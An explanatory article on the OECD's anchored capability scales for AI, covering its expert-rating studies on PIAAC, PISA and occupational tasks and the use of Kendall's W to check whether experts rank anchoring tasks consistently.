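# Anchored capability scales for AI: levels defined by tasks that experts rank consistently

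## What is an anchored capability scale, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An anchored capability scale uses a few ordered levels to describe how well artificial intelligence (AI) performs in one ability, such as understanding written text. Concrete tasks show what each level means, and experts must agree on how to rank those tasks by difficulty. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs the PISA school tests, set out the method in 2023 and published first beta versions of nine scales in June 2025. It wrote them for policy makers and others who must make decisions about AI but cannot judge the technical literature themselves.

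That literature mostly offers such people benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and developers use it to compare their systems. The OECD's 2025 article *From PISA to AI* gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. This means o1 answered about 89% of the questions correctly. A researcher can compare that figure with other models' scores, but an official in a labour ministry cannot tell from it whether o1 could deal with a tenant's letter of complaint, or how a competent clerk would have done on the same questions.

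Reading more benchmarks would not help the official much. Stuart Elliott's 2023 chapter *Project goals, constraints and next steps* summarises what the OECD learnt from trying to use them. There are potentially thousands of benchmarks, which vary in nature and quality, and no consistent taxonomy for sorting them. Once systems succeed at one, researchers move on to a harder one, so an outsider following the results from year to year loses the series just when AI has become good at the task. Most benchmarks give no human result. Where there is one, it often comes from a small sample, which may be a random group for one benchmark and trained experts for another, so "better than humans" means different things.

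### Levels, anchoring tasks and evidence

Written comprehension is the ability that Elliott picked to illustrate the idea. A scale for it might look like this one, with levels and tasks made up for the purpose:

| Level | Level descriptor | Anchoring task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Weighs conflicting specialist texts as an expert reader would | Read five reports that disagree about why a bridge collapsed, and say which explanation has the best support |
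| 3 | Summarises a long text and keeps its qualifications | Reduce a 60-page report on a flood to one page without turning "may have contributed" into "caused" |
| 2 | Answers questions worded differently from the text | Say why residents stayed at home, from a news report that never uses the word "stayed" |
| 1 | Finds text that matches a given word | Find the line in a medicine leaflet that mentions "children" |

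A level descriptor such as "summarises a long text" is general, so without an anchoring task each reader imagines a different text and a different standard. The task is a single case, specific enough for two people to agree on whether a system has done it.

The levels are ordered by difficulty for AI systems, which may differ from difficulty for people. Finding every mention of one surname in 10,000 pages would take a person weeks, but software has been able to do it in seconds for decades. Elliott therefore wanted anchors that AI experts rank consistently, though he also required that non-experts be able to understand them. The Language scale that the OECD later published follows the order of difficulty for AI. Its typical task at level 1, the lowest, is keyword-based web search, and at level 2 it is syntactic parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure.

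The level numbers are ordinal, so they show that level 3 is harder than level 2 but not how much harder. The four levels above could be renumbered 1, 2, 10 and 50 without losing any information. Arithmetic on levels is therefore unsafe. A rise from 2 to 4 does not mean that ability has doubled, and an average over several scales has no clear meaning. The same number on two scales also need not stand for an equal achievement. The OECD acknowledges that its scales differ over hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent falsehoods. The scale for knowledge, learning and memory puts the solution at level 5, while the scale for metacognition and critical thinking already has critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3.

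Elliott distinguished two kinds of evidence for placing AI on a scale. Direct measures are results from running AI systems on tasks. They include benchmarks, competitions in which several groups build systems for the same test problem, and formal evaluations, which look more closely at where different approaches succeed and fail within a domain. Expert judgement is a specialist's estimate of what AI can do, or of how hard a task is, made without running a system. The two are not fully independent, because experts draw on the direct results they know about.

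Elliott argued for using both expert judgement and benchmarks because benchmarks are not always available. While a task such as the bridge reports at level 4 is far too hard for any system, nobody runs a benchmark on it, and the only evidence is expert opinion that no system can do it. Once researchers start working on such tasks, benchmarks appear, and these are better evidence than expert opinion because some experts will not have kept up with the newest systems and so will disagree with the rest. When systems can do the task dependably, researchers stop measuring it, and expert judgement is again the only evidence. Elliott expected experts to agree fairly readily about tasks that are much too easy or much too hard for current systems, but he had not yet shown this.

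Even in the middle stage, someone has to choose which benchmarks to use and say what they don't measure. The mapping is the reasoning that leads from direct measures to a level. The rating is the level that the mapping gives the best AI systems at a stated date.

### The AIFS project and its four requirements

The scales come from the AI and the Future of Skills (AIFS) project, which the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation began in 2019 after a pilot study in 2016. The foreword to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021) describes the aim as a "PISA for AI". At that stage, the project planned to have experts judge whether AI could answer questions from tests made for people. The experts had trouble making these judgements, so the project moved towards developing its own scales.

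The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* adds a second model, taken from economics. Its premise is that policy makers and the public could use measures of AI comparable to economic growth, price inflation or the unemployment rate. To measure inflation, a statistical office collects many prices, combines them by a published procedure and announces one figure on a known date. Few people who use the figure have seen the prices, but unions and finance ministries act on it because the office calculates it the same way each time and anyone who wants more detail can look up food or energy separately. AIFS wanted indicators of AI that people could rely on in the same way. Capability levels have no unit, however, so level 4 is not twice level 2 in the way that 4% inflation is twice 2%.

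Any measure should be valid, reliable and fair, and the OECD set four further requirements for its AI measures. They should be understandable, which the project took to mean 5 to 10 measures in all, each with a few levels and a description in words of what AI can do at each level. They should also be comprehensive, covering every aspect of AI that bears on its large-scale effects, which is hard to do with so few measures. The OECD therefore chose to build each one from many components that interested users could consult separately, much as they can look up food and energy prices separately from overall inflation.

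The third requirement is that the measures be repeatable. AI changes quickly, so the assessment has to be repeated at regular intervals, which requires standardised instruments and an institution with an established way of getting experts' input. Finally, the measures should be policy relevant. For AIFS, this means comparing AI with people, so that a ministry can see where AI might replace workers and where it might support them. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a later OECD paper, gives an example of such a comparison. It compares AI's capabilities with the requirements of each occupation and computes an index of the gap; a low value means that current systems come close to meeting those requirements.

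In *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, the 2025 report that presented the nine scales, the OECD kept three of the four names and changed "repeatable" to "responsive", meaning that it tracks progress through systematic updates. This requirement is demanding. The OECD finalised the ratings in November 2024, about seven months before publishing them, and left the "reasoning models" o3 and DeepSeek's R1 for the next edition.

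### The 2023 design in four steps

Elliott's chapter sets out four steps for building the scales. First, a large group of AI experts from several disciplines develops anchoring tasks that make sense to both specialists and laypeople, focusing on those that the experts consistently rank in the same order of difficulty. Second, the group extends each scale upwards, at least to the performance of human experts, with tasks that experts agree no system built with today's methods can do reliably. Third, a small team that specialises in the ability works out which part of the scale existing direct measures cover, and maps the results within that part to levels, showing partial as well as full success. Fourth, other experts in the same field review the mapping.

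This procedure deals with short-lived benchmarks by separating the meaning of a level from the evidence that AI has reached it. If a benchmark of questions about news reports stops being useful, the team can replace it without changing the definition of level 2 on the comprehension scale. However, the scale then depends heavily on its anchors. If two equally competent groups of experts would rank the flood report and the bridge reports in opposite orders, the distinction between levels 3 and 4 is invalid, whatever the benchmark results.

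### How PISA and PIAAC describe human ability

The OECD had already long described human ability by levels. PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, tests 15-year-olds in science, reading and mathematics. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) reports that more than 760,000 of them, from 91 countries and economies, took part in the 2025 round. The Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC) tests adults in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. Both programmes report results in points, divide the points into levels, and describe what people at each level can do, using test questions as illustrations.

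In science, for instance, Level 2 begins at 410 points. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* describes students at this level as able to find the evidence in a graph or table that supports a claim, and to judge a source by one basic criterion, such as expertise. Level 6 begins at 708 points, and students there can evaluate alternative designs for an investigation and justify decisions in unfamiliar contexts. On average across OECD countries, 26% of students are below Level 2, which PISA treats as the baseline for taking part in society. The descriptor shows a minister what these students cannot yet do, while "below 410 points" would mean very little. Schleicher writes that low performers in mathematics could have trouble relating units to price when they buy groceries.

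PIAAC's literacy scale is the closest to the running example. At its highest level, which starts at 376 points, a task may require the reader to combine information from several dense texts and judge how reliable the sources are, which is close to what the bridge reports call for.

AIFS could not adopt these tests' way of establishing difficulty. PISA and PIAAC compute difficulty from people's answers, using item response theory, a family of statistical models that places people and questions on the same scale. In the simplest of these models, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)). The probability is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it rises with ability. With enough answers, statisticians can estimate the abilities and difficulties together. The models in actual use are more elaborate, but they also count a question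 as hard because many people got it wrong, whatever experts thought of it beforehand. The scale also gives each level a width in points. In PISA science, the lower limits of adjacent levels from 1b to 6 are 74 or 75 points apart.

Nothing comparable exists for AI. Few systems are worth rating at any one time, many of them are similar, and next year's will be different. The OECD reports that experts raised another problem early in the project. Human tests assume that a person who does well on one task has an underlying ability that carries over to others, but this may not hold for machines. A system might answer a Level 5 PISA question and fail a Level 2 one, in which case no single point on the student scale would describe its ability. An anchored scale only partly avoids this problem, because a rating of level 3 still implies mastery of levels 1 and 2, but its builders can at least choose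 and order tasks with AI in mind. They base the order on consistent rankings by a group of experts, whereas PISA uses the answers of hundreds of thousands of students.

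## What happened when experts rated AI on tests made for people?

Before the AIFS team designed its own scales, it asked computer scientists whether AI could pass existing tests for people. Between 2016 and 2022 they rated AI on PIAAC's literacy and numeracy questions, on science questions from PISA and on practical tasks from occupational examinations. All these ratings predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They are useful now as a record of what happens when specialists estimate what AI can do, and of how the OECD came to want anchoring tasks.

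The OECD's *Setting the stage*, the opening chapter of its report on the PIAAC studies, lists advantages of using human tests to rate AI. The questions are specific, so experts don't have to guess what "reading" means. Another panel can rate the same questions years later, and results for people already exist. But a machine's success on one task may not carry over to others, and tests for people also rely on skills that people are assumed to have, such as eyesight and common sense. In one PIAAC question, people have to count packaged bottles in a picture. Most adults find it easy, but the OECD reports that experts in the 2016 pilot gave AI their lowest rating on it, because the packaging makes many of the bottles unrecognisable to a machine. Software can count easily, so the low rating is poor evidence about AI's numeracy.

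| Date | Experts | What they rated | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 11 | PIAAC literacy, numeracy and problem solving | Yes, Maybe, No |
| December 2021 | 11 | PIAAC literacy and numeracy | Confidence from 0% to 100% in five steps, or "Don't know" |
| September 2022 | 4 | PIAAC numeracy again, with a reframed question | As in December 2021 |
| Summer and autumn 2022 | 12, then 33 others online | 20 PISA science questions | Confidence; the online group could give any figure from 0% to 100% |
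| July 2022 | 12 | 13 occupational tasks | As in December 2021 |

### Adult literacy and numeracy

For the pilot, 11 computer scientists met for two days and discussed which of PIAAC's questions AI could answer. Because nobody had built a system for PIAAC, the experts had to imagine a research team adapting published techniques with up to USD 1 million and one year. Their ratings put AI close to adults at Level 2, on a scale that runs from below Level 1 to Level 5. "Maybe" was a poor answer option because, as the OECD found, some experts used it when they did not know and others used it for a hesitant Yes.

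In December 2021 the OECD asked another panel of 11 experts, six of whom had taken part in the pilot, how confident they were that AI could answer each of 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions. A rating of 0% meant that AI certainly could not, and 25% that it probably could not. The procedure followed the Delphi method, in which experts rate independently, see how the group rated, and then rate again, ideally until they agree. The panel had two weeks to complete the online survey. Ten days later they spent four hours discussing the questions on which they had disagreed most. They could change their ratings afterwards, but none of them did.

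The OECD combined the 11 sets of ratings by majority rule. It counted ratings of 75% and 100% as Yes and 0% and 25% as No, and left out the other answers. A question counted as solvable if more than half of the remaining experts said Yes. AI's score on the test was the percentage of solvable questions, which a reader can compare with the percentage that a person answers correctly.

In literacy this worked fairly well. The success rate experts expected of AI rose from 55% in 2016 to 80% in 2021. Language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 had appeared in between, so the direction at least was right. Elliott adds that the ratings were closer together than in 2016 and that experts who took part both times were consistent. According to the OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*, most experts thought AI could answer every question at Level 1 or below, 93% of those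 at Level 2 and around 70% of the harder ones, which is roughly the profile of an adult at Level 3. When the OECD required two-thirds of the experts to agree, 48 of the 57 questions still met the threshold, and the results changed little except at the hardest levels, where few questions remained. But individual experts still disagreed widely. Counting only Yes and No answers, the most pessimistic thought AI could solve 46% of the questions and the most optimistic, all of them.

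The experts' ratings of AI's expected success in numeracy fell slightly overall from 2016, and the OECD gives falls of 16 percentage points at Level 3 and 35 points at Level 4 and above. Elliott calls these results "not plausible". The techniques available in 2016 were still available, and the experts thought that AI's numeracy had probably changed little, according to the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). The fall must therefore have come from the way they rated it.

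The experts' individual averages varied more in numeracy than in literacy or PISA science. Four specialists in mathematical reasoning later joined the numeracy study, bringing the number of raters to 15. Five of the 15 gave AI an average of 20% or less, and four gave it 80% or more. The OECD calculated the standard deviation of the experts' averages, which measures how far they typically lie from the group's mean. In numeracy it was 22.3 points in 2016 and 35.1 in 2021. In literacy and PISA science it stayed between 14.5 and 17.3.

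When a panel is almost evenly split, the majority rule exaggerates small changes. If six of 11 experts say Yes, a question counts as solvable, but if one of the six switches to No, it counts as unsolvable, even though the share saying Yes has only fallen from 55% to 45%. The OECD reports that a single vote often decided the numeracy questions. Two-thirds of the raters agreed on only 18 of the 56 questions.

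The experts expressed doubt less often about numeracy than about literacy, even though their numeracy ratings were less trustworthy. "Maybe" and "Don't know" made up 12% of their answers in numeracy and 20% in literacy.

### What kind of system did the experts imagine?

During the discussion, the experts turned out to have interpreted their task differently. The OECD had told them to imagine one system for the whole numeracy test, but some had treated each type of question as a separate problem. The OECD gives the example of a Level 2 question that asks how much a salesperson can claim for the last trip in her logbook. The answer is the number of miles multiplied by a rate per mile, plus a fixed daily amount. One group rated AI high, arguing that developers could train a question-answering system on enough similar tables. The other group accepted this for the logbook question alone, but rated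 AI low because they doubted that anyone could build a single system that also handled all the other questions, with their graphs, maps and images.

Both positions are reasonable and compatible. But on the first reading, almost any question is solvable, because someone can always build a system for it. One of the optimists proposed a program that would identify each question's type and pass it to a system trained on that type. The experts thought such a program feasible but "brittle", meaning that small changes to the tasks could make it fail. A high PIAAC score from it would show very little about its numeracy.

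The same ambiguity affected literacy. Some experts assumed that a system could often find the answer by matching the wording of a question to a passage, while others assumed that it would have to interpret the passage. The ambiguity caused fewer problems in literacy, probably because the questions are mostly text and resemble problems that AI researchers already worked on. The experts compared them to SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages. Numeracy questions come in more formats, and few researchers were interested in them before 2021.

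The AIFS team responded by reframing the rating task in three steps. First, the experts read a description of the skill from PIAAC's own assessment framework, along with nine sample questions of varying difficulty and format. Next, they outlined one system that a team could build with current techniques to cover the whole domain. They then rated whether that system could answer each question on the test. Describing the system first made it harder for experts to imagine a different one when a question used a map or a bar chart.

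The team changed two other instructions at the experts' suggestion. It replaced the USD 1 million budget with the cost of a major commercial AI project. It also let experts assume some reformatting of the questions, so that a system would not fail merely because it could not click on an answer.

The four specialists in mathematical reasoning tried this version in September 2022. The standard deviation of their averages was 24.0 points, lower than the first panel's 35.1 but still well above the figures for literacy. With four raters, this is a rough number. One rated AI very low, one rated it mostly high, and two were in the middle. This time they all understood the scope of the test in the same way, but they differed over the year of preparation that the instructions allowed.

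Google's Minerva and other language models adapted to mathematics had recently appeared. The three experts who gave middle or high ratings argued that, at this pace, a development team would succeed within the year. The fourth also expected the techniques to solve the test in a year's time, but he rated them as they stood, when they could not yet do so. All four held much the same view of the present and the near future but gave very different numbers, which the OECD describes as quantitative disagreement with qualitative agreement. It concluded that it should shorten the time frame. Allowing a year's preparation matters little when a field moves slowly, but progress in 2022 was fast enough that it turned a rating of current AI into a forecast.

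The panels agreed more when the OECD asked them for forecasts. The OECD reports that the panels expected AI to be able to solve all of both tests by 2026.

### A larger panel for PISA science

Asking more experts might make the results more stable. The OECD tried this in 2022 with 20 published PISA science questions and the reframed instructions. It compared two approaches from the literature on expert judgement. In the "behavioural" approach, a few experts discuss the questions in depth and try to agree. In the "mathematical" approach, many experts give their ratings alone. The hope is that their random errors will cancel out and that forceful colleagues won't sway them.

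Twelve experts who already knew the project took the first route. They received the questions in advance, rated them online and then met to discuss the results. For the second route, the OECD contacted 189 other computer scientists. Of these, 63 expressed interest and 33 completed the survey, and payment had a strong influence on whether they took part. They had no contact with one another. This time the OECD averaged all the ratings instead of taking majorities:

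| Difficulty of the question | Mean confidence, 12 experts | Mean confidence, 33 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 62% | 53% |
| Levels 5 and 6 | 56% | 45% |

These percentages mean something different from the PIAAC percentages. A mean confidence of 62% does not imply that AI would answer 62% of the questions, and the OECD warns that such averages are not comparable to human scores.

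Both groups expected AI to have more difficulty with questions that were harder for students, and the larger group was somewhat less confident throughout. Ratings varied by a similar amount within each group. The standard error of a panel's mean is its typical distance from the mean that a very large panel would give. If the experts' errors are independent, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of experts. With a standard deviation of 16 points, which is about what the OECD found, the standard error is 4.6 points for 12 experts and 2.8 for 33. Much of the difference between the two columns could therefore be due to who happened to be in each group.

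The formula also overstates the benefit of a larger panel, because experts who read the same papers can share a misconception that adding more of them won't correct. Elliott estimates that only several hundred qualified people worldwide might be willing to take part. The OECD decided to return to small groups of experts it knew.

### How well did the pooled ratings match GPT-3.5?

The OECD also used the PISA study to check expert judgement against a real system. In 2023 it had AI researchers test GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on PISA questions, including 16 of the science questions that the experts had rated. GPT-3.5 answered 12 of the 16 correctly. The experts' mean rating was high for 11 of these 12 and 47% for the other. Of the four questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, the experts had rated two as unlikely to be solvable and two as likely, at 55% and 62%.

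With 50% as the dividing line, the experts were right about 13 of the 16 questions. Elliott concludes that their pooled judgements gave valid results about the AI of the time, even though the experts had trouble agreeing on numbers.

The experts' predictions closely matched GPT-3.5's results, with 13 of 16 correct, but the sample is small, and predicting success every time would have been right on 12. The experts expected GPT-3.5 to fail three questions, and it failed two of them. Three questions picked at random would include at least two failures about one time in seven. More impressively, the experts were right whenever they were confident as a group. Their three mistakes came at ratings of 47%, 55% and 62%, where the panel was close to undecided.

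The test also differed from the one the experts had in mind. They had rated an imagined system that its developers had prepared for PISA science, whereas GPT-3.5 was a general-purpose model. The questions came from the 2006 and 2015 rounds and had been public for years, so some of them may have been in its training data. The first difference would tend to lower GPT-3.5's score and the second to raise it, but nobody has measured either effect.

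Even so, the comparison is a reason not to dismiss a panel because its members disagree. The experts' individual averages were typically about 15 points from the group's mean, but that mean was still a good guide to what GPT-3.5 could do. One expert may rate AI too low because they haven't heard of a recent system, while another may rate it too high because a demonstration impressed them too much. Averaging their ratings offsets these errors and gives a better estimate than either rating alone.

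But the errors can only cancel out if everyone is answering the same question. Suppose half of a numeracy panel is thinking of a specialised system and gives it 90%, while the other half is thinking of a general one and gives it 10%. The average is 50%, which is wrong for both systems. Adding a hundred experts who split the same way would make the 50% look more precise without making it more accurate.

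The size of the disagreement does not show which of these cases applies. In the PIAAC studies, the OECD found out by letting the experts talk to each other. In an online survey without discussion, the split over numeracy might have looked like ordinary uncertainty about mathematics. The chance for experts to discuss their answers is a better reason to use small panels than their lower cost.

### Occupational tasks

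Literacy and science tests leave out most of what people do at work, such as moving a patient or bending a piece of metal, so the OECD turned to the exams that certify workers for their occupations. Kalamova describes the resulting studies in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*. In July 2022, 12 experts rated AI on 13 tasks from six occupations, taken from German and American exams. The tasks included a nurse moving a paralysed patient and a cosmetologist giving a manicure. The experts said how confident they were that AI, including robots, could carry out each task, and which of its steps AI could do by itself.

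The tasks' mean ratings ranged from 10% to 92%. Experts rated written questions for dental assistants well above tasks that need precise hands. On nine of the 13 tasks, at least seven experts agreed, judging four feasible and five not feasible. Each expert's average rating across the tasks also varied less than in numeracy. Ten of the 12 averages were between 40% and 60%, and the other two were 30% and 73%.

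In discussion, though, the experts were less sure what they had rated. Many knew little about hairdressing or metalwork, and some searched the internet to find out what the jobs involved. One task was to make a three-dimensional computer model of a part, but the description didn't specify the part. Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings than tasks with long ones. The manicure, for instance, had a short description and a mean rating of 35%, while chemical hair waving had a long one and got 19%. Kalamova points out that a manicure may be easier and safer for a robot, but also that a short description can hide difficulties. The wording of a task may therefore affect how hard experts think it is, which would be a problem for any scale that relies on their rankings.

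The experts also warned that errors build up over a series of steps. If a robot performs each of ten steps correctly 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all ten only about 60% of the time. Someone could therefore be right to doubt that a robot can complete a task even if they consider every step feasible.

When the experts explained their ratings, they tended to name the capabilities that AI lacked for the task, and they seemed to agree on these. The OECD based the second round, in September 2022, on this observation. It dropped four of the tasks, added videos of the work and asked the experts to rate capabilities one at a time. It took 18 capability categories from a 2017 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, and picked the few that seemed most relevant to each task. Each category had three levels, and the experts chose the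 level current AI had reached and the level a person needed for the task.

A capability counted as met if AI's level was at least as high as the task required, and the task's score was the share of its required capabilities that AI met. This gave every capability the same weight. If moving a patient takes five capabilities and a robot has all of them except dexterity, the score is 80% even though the robot can't move the patient. The scores agreed with the confidence ratings from July for some tasks but not others.

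Elliott calls the exercise "only a partial success", mainly because the levels had no concrete descriptions and the experts confused the level that AI had reached with the level that the task required. The lack of concrete descriptions is clear in the levels for understanding natural language, which were low, moderate and high comprehension, with a few words on accuracy and nuance. A system might reduce the 60-page flood report from the earlier example to one page but sometimes change "may have contributed" to "caused". Two experts could know exactly what this system does and still disagree about whether its comprehension is moderate or high, because the wording doesn't determine which level applies.

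Some levels had examples, but these were few and did not always help. Picking up an egg clearly illustrates the middle level of fine motor skill. But the lowest level of language generation had the example "web crawl results", which the experts thought belonged under information retrieval, a separate category. The lowest level of social and emotional sensing had the same examples as the lowest level of sensory perception, including reading the temperature. The top level of many categories was simply "human-like" performance, and the experts did not know which humans this meant or whether to judge by speed, accuracy or something else. Many resorted to answering "Don't know".

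The second fault was in the questionnaire's wording. Experts had to rate AI's level "in the context of this occupational task", and some could not tell whether this meant what AI can do in general or how well it would do in this job. For example, if a system understands language well but the task requires understanding only simple instructions, an expert might rate the system at level 3 for what it can do or at level 1 for what the task requires.

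The experts wanted to keep the approach. They told the OECD that it helped to think about separate capabilities, and they complained mostly about the scales. According to Kalamova, they asked for at least five levels in most categories, clear thresholds between levels and real examples for each category. They also advised against using the word "human" in the labels. The OECD concluded that every level needed an anchor task. Its model was O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which illustrates levels of ability with specific tasks.

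## How are anchoring tasks chosen so that experts agree on their order?

The OECD decided that every level needed an anchor task. Elliott requires that these tasks make sense to both specialists and laypeople, and that a large, multidisciplinary group of experts rank their difficulty consistently. In his chapter, he doesn't specify a statistic for consistency, a threshold or a minimum group size.

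Officials need tasks they can understand, and AI experts need tasks described in enough detail to rate. Few officials know what syntactic parsing involves, though a computational linguist does. Everyone knows what a manicure is, but the AI experts in Kalamova's occupational studies had to make assumptions when they rated such tasks, and they asked for more detail in their feedback. They pointed out that an object's weight, size and fragility affect how hard it is for a robot to handle, and that hair type matters in chemical waving. They also distinguished controlled places such as factories from homes, where conditions vary more.

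Picking objects out of a cluttered space comes close to satisfying both experts and lay readers. Anyone can picture it, and Kalamova reports a consensus among the experts that it remained hard for robots. The task still needs its conditions written down, because picking from a bin of identical steel bolts is a different problem from picking from a kitchen drawer. Adding conditions reduces how much the experts have to guess, but it also gives lay readers more to take in.

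### Ranking tasks is different from judging what AI can do

In the earlier rating studies, experts said how confident they were that AI could do a task. In a ranking, they say which of two tasks is harder, and they can agree on that even when their confidence ratings differ. Suppose one expert gives three tasks confidence ratings of 60%, 40% and 20%, and another gives them 90%, 70% and 50%. Their ratings differ by 30 points on every task, but both experts rank the tasks in the same order.

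Some of the disagreement that troubled the OECD arose because some experts were more optimistic than others across a whole test. That difference doesn't affect rankings. The two panels on PISA science differed in confidence but put the three bands of questions in the same order, which hints that experts may agree more on order than on confidence. This is an easy test of agreement, because each band's figure averages several questions and many experts.

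Asking the experts to rank the questions would not have fixed the numeracy study. An expert who imagined a separate system for each type of question had little reason to call one question harder than another, while an expert who imagined a single system would have ranked the unusual maps and charts among the hardest. A panel that ranks tasks therefore still has to know what sort of system to imagine and what "harder" means. A harder task could be one that fewer of today's systems can do, or one that needs more research. These usually go together, but if nobody has worked on a task, there may be no system that can do it even though a small project would be enough to build one.

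Elliott assumes that experts agree on the feasibility of tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for current systems, and disagree on that of tasks under active research. The assumption does not cover how experts would rank the tasks.

Kalamova's first study is a rough test of this premise. Most of the panel agreed on the nine tasks it rated most and least feasible, and it split on the four in between, as Elliott predicted. However, seven out of 12 is a weak standard for agreement, and the pattern is partly arithmetic. Ratings can only run from 0% to 100%, so they can't vary as much when their average is near either end. The standard deviation can reach 50 points when the average is 50%, but only 30 points when it is 10%, because √(10 × 90) = 30. The majority on nine of the 13 tasks is more informative, since the panel could have split on all of them.

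Even if experts fully agree on which tasks AI can do, their answers only sort the tasks into two groups. If they all say that AI can do tasks A and B but not D and E, their answers do not show whether E is harder than D. A scale with several levels above current AI needs that order, and experts can only provide it by ranking tasks that no system can do. Conversely, experts who disagree about whether AI can summarise the 60-page flood report may all agree that this is harder than finding a word in a medicine leaflet.

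### Measuring consistency with Kendall's W

Kendall's coefficient of concordance, or W, measures how closely several judges agree when ranking the same things. Baret, Révai and colleagues mention it as one way to measure consensus in the OECD volume's chapter on collecting expert judgement. AIFS mostly used majorities and measures of spread. It also tried kappa, which compares agreement among raters with the agreement expected by chance, and generally found low agreement. These results are for ratings of feasibility, so they do not establish how consistently the same experts would have ranked the tasks.

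For m experts who rank n tasks, with no ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each task's rank total and the mean of those totals. When the experts agree, the easiest task gets the lowest rank from everyone and the hardest gets the highest, so the totals are far apart and S is large. When their rankings cancel out, the totals are close to the mean and S is small. As Legendre explains in *Species Associations* (2005), the rest of the formula divides S by its largest possible value, so W ranges from 0 to 1.

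Suppose four experts rank five written comprehension tasks, with 1 as the easiest. Tasks A, B, D and E come from the example scale at the start, and task C is new.

| Task | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Find the line in a medicine leaflet that mentions "children" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B. Say why residents stayed at home, from a differently worded news report | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
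| C. Work out which screws a shelf needs, from a leaflet of text and drawings | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| D. Reduce a 60-page flood report to one page and keep its qualifications | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| E. Weigh five conflicting reports on a bridge collapse | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 19 |

The mean total is 12. The differences from it are −7, −2, −1, 3 and 7, and their squares add up to S = 112. The formula gives W = (12 × 112) / (16 × 120) = 0.70. If the experts agreed perfectly, the totals would be 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and S would be 160. Dividing the actual S by this value gives the same result, 112 / 160 = 0.70.

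All the disagreement comes from task C. If the panel removes it, every expert ranks the remaining tasks in the order A, B, D, E, so W = 1. Under Elliott's rule, only these four tasks could serve as anchors.

Whether 0.70 is high enough is a matter of convention. *Identification of Behavior Change Techniques and Engagement Strategies*, a study that used expert consensus to design an app for people who want to drink less, treats 0.5 as moderate agreement and 0.7 as strong. *Factors that favor or hinder the acquisition of a digital culture*, a study of large organisations in Chile, classes values between 0.5 and 0.7 as good. Its 23 experts had a W of 0.513 for the factors that met a separate consensus criterion and 0.424 for those that did not. Both values were statistically significant at the 0.001 level.

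Statistical significance is therefore a weak standard here. Legendre explains that the test's null hypothesis is that the judges' rankings are independent, and that rejecting it shows only that at least one judge agrees with some of the others. In the made-up case, the test statistic is m(n − 1)W = 11.2. If the experts ranked at random, the usual chi-square approximation gives about a 2% chance of a value at least this high. Legendre's simulations found this approximation too cautious when there are few judges, so the true probability is, if anything, lower. Even so, the result doesn't show that the experts agree on where C belongs.

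W also hides who disagrees with whom. Legendre gives its relation to the average of the Spearman correlations between all pairs of judges, which run from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones:

W = ((m − 1)r̄ + 1) / m

In the example, the average correlation, r̄, is 0.6. Experts 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, but experts 3 and 4 have a correlation of zero. A panel can therefore reach "strong" agreement even when the rankings of two of its four members are uncorrelated with each other. The same formula shows that a fixed threshold for W represents different levels of agreement for panels of different sizes. If the correlations average zero, W is 1/m, which is 0.5 for two experts, 0.25 for four and 0.02 for fifty.

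W also depends on which tasks are included. It is only 0.44 for B, C and D alone, but adding A at the easy end and E at the hard end raises it to 0.70, even though the experts rank B, C and D exactly as before. Adding a few trivial tasks and a few impossible ones would therefore raise W. Comparing neighbouring tasks is more useful for a capability scale because, unlike W, it shows where the scale is weak. All four experts put A below B and D below E, three put C below D, and only two put B below C.

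Experts may also rate two tasks as equally difficult, which is likely if they sort a long list into five levels. Each tied task then gets the mean of the ranks the tied tasks would have occupied, and a version of the formula corrects for the ties.

Despite these limits, publishing a number is better than reporting that the experts broadly agreed. *Strategic equity compensation*, a study of how companies pay staff in shares, cites guidelines for Delphi studies that ask for a figure such as W to support any claim of consensus. The AIFS team had reason to want such a figure, since Baret and colleagues report that its experts often agreed in discussion while their ratings stayed far apart. The builders of a scale should also fix the threshold before the ranking starts. Holey, Feeley and colleagues observe that the criteria for ending a Delphi study are often subjective. Without a fixed threshold,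 a team can keep holding rounds until the figure looks acceptable.

Choosing tasks because experts agreed on their order inflates the W of the tasks that remain. Suppose four experts ranked 20 tasks at random. The chance that all four would put any given three tasks in the same order is (1/6)³, or one in 216. Since 20 tasks contain 1,140 different sets of three, about five sets would show perfect agreement by luck. Real experts don't rank at random, and chance agreement on five tasks is much rarer, but selection still biases W upward. A second panel that hasn't seen the first panel's rankings can check for this bias by ranking the remaining tasks.

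### Earlier scales that kept items by agreement

Psychologists have selected items in this way for about a century. Louis Thurstone and Ernest Chave described their version, the method of equal-appearing intervals, in *The Measurement of Attitude* (1929). To measure attitudes to the church, they collected 130 statements, some admiring and some hostile, and had 300 judges sort them into eleven piles from most to least favourable. The judges were told to consider only how favourable a statement was, not whether they agreed with it. A statement's position on the scale was the median of its placements. Its Q-value was the distance between the lower and upper quartiles, which span the middle half of the placements. A large Q meant that judges read the statement differently, and Thurstone and Chave treated it as a reason to drop the statement.

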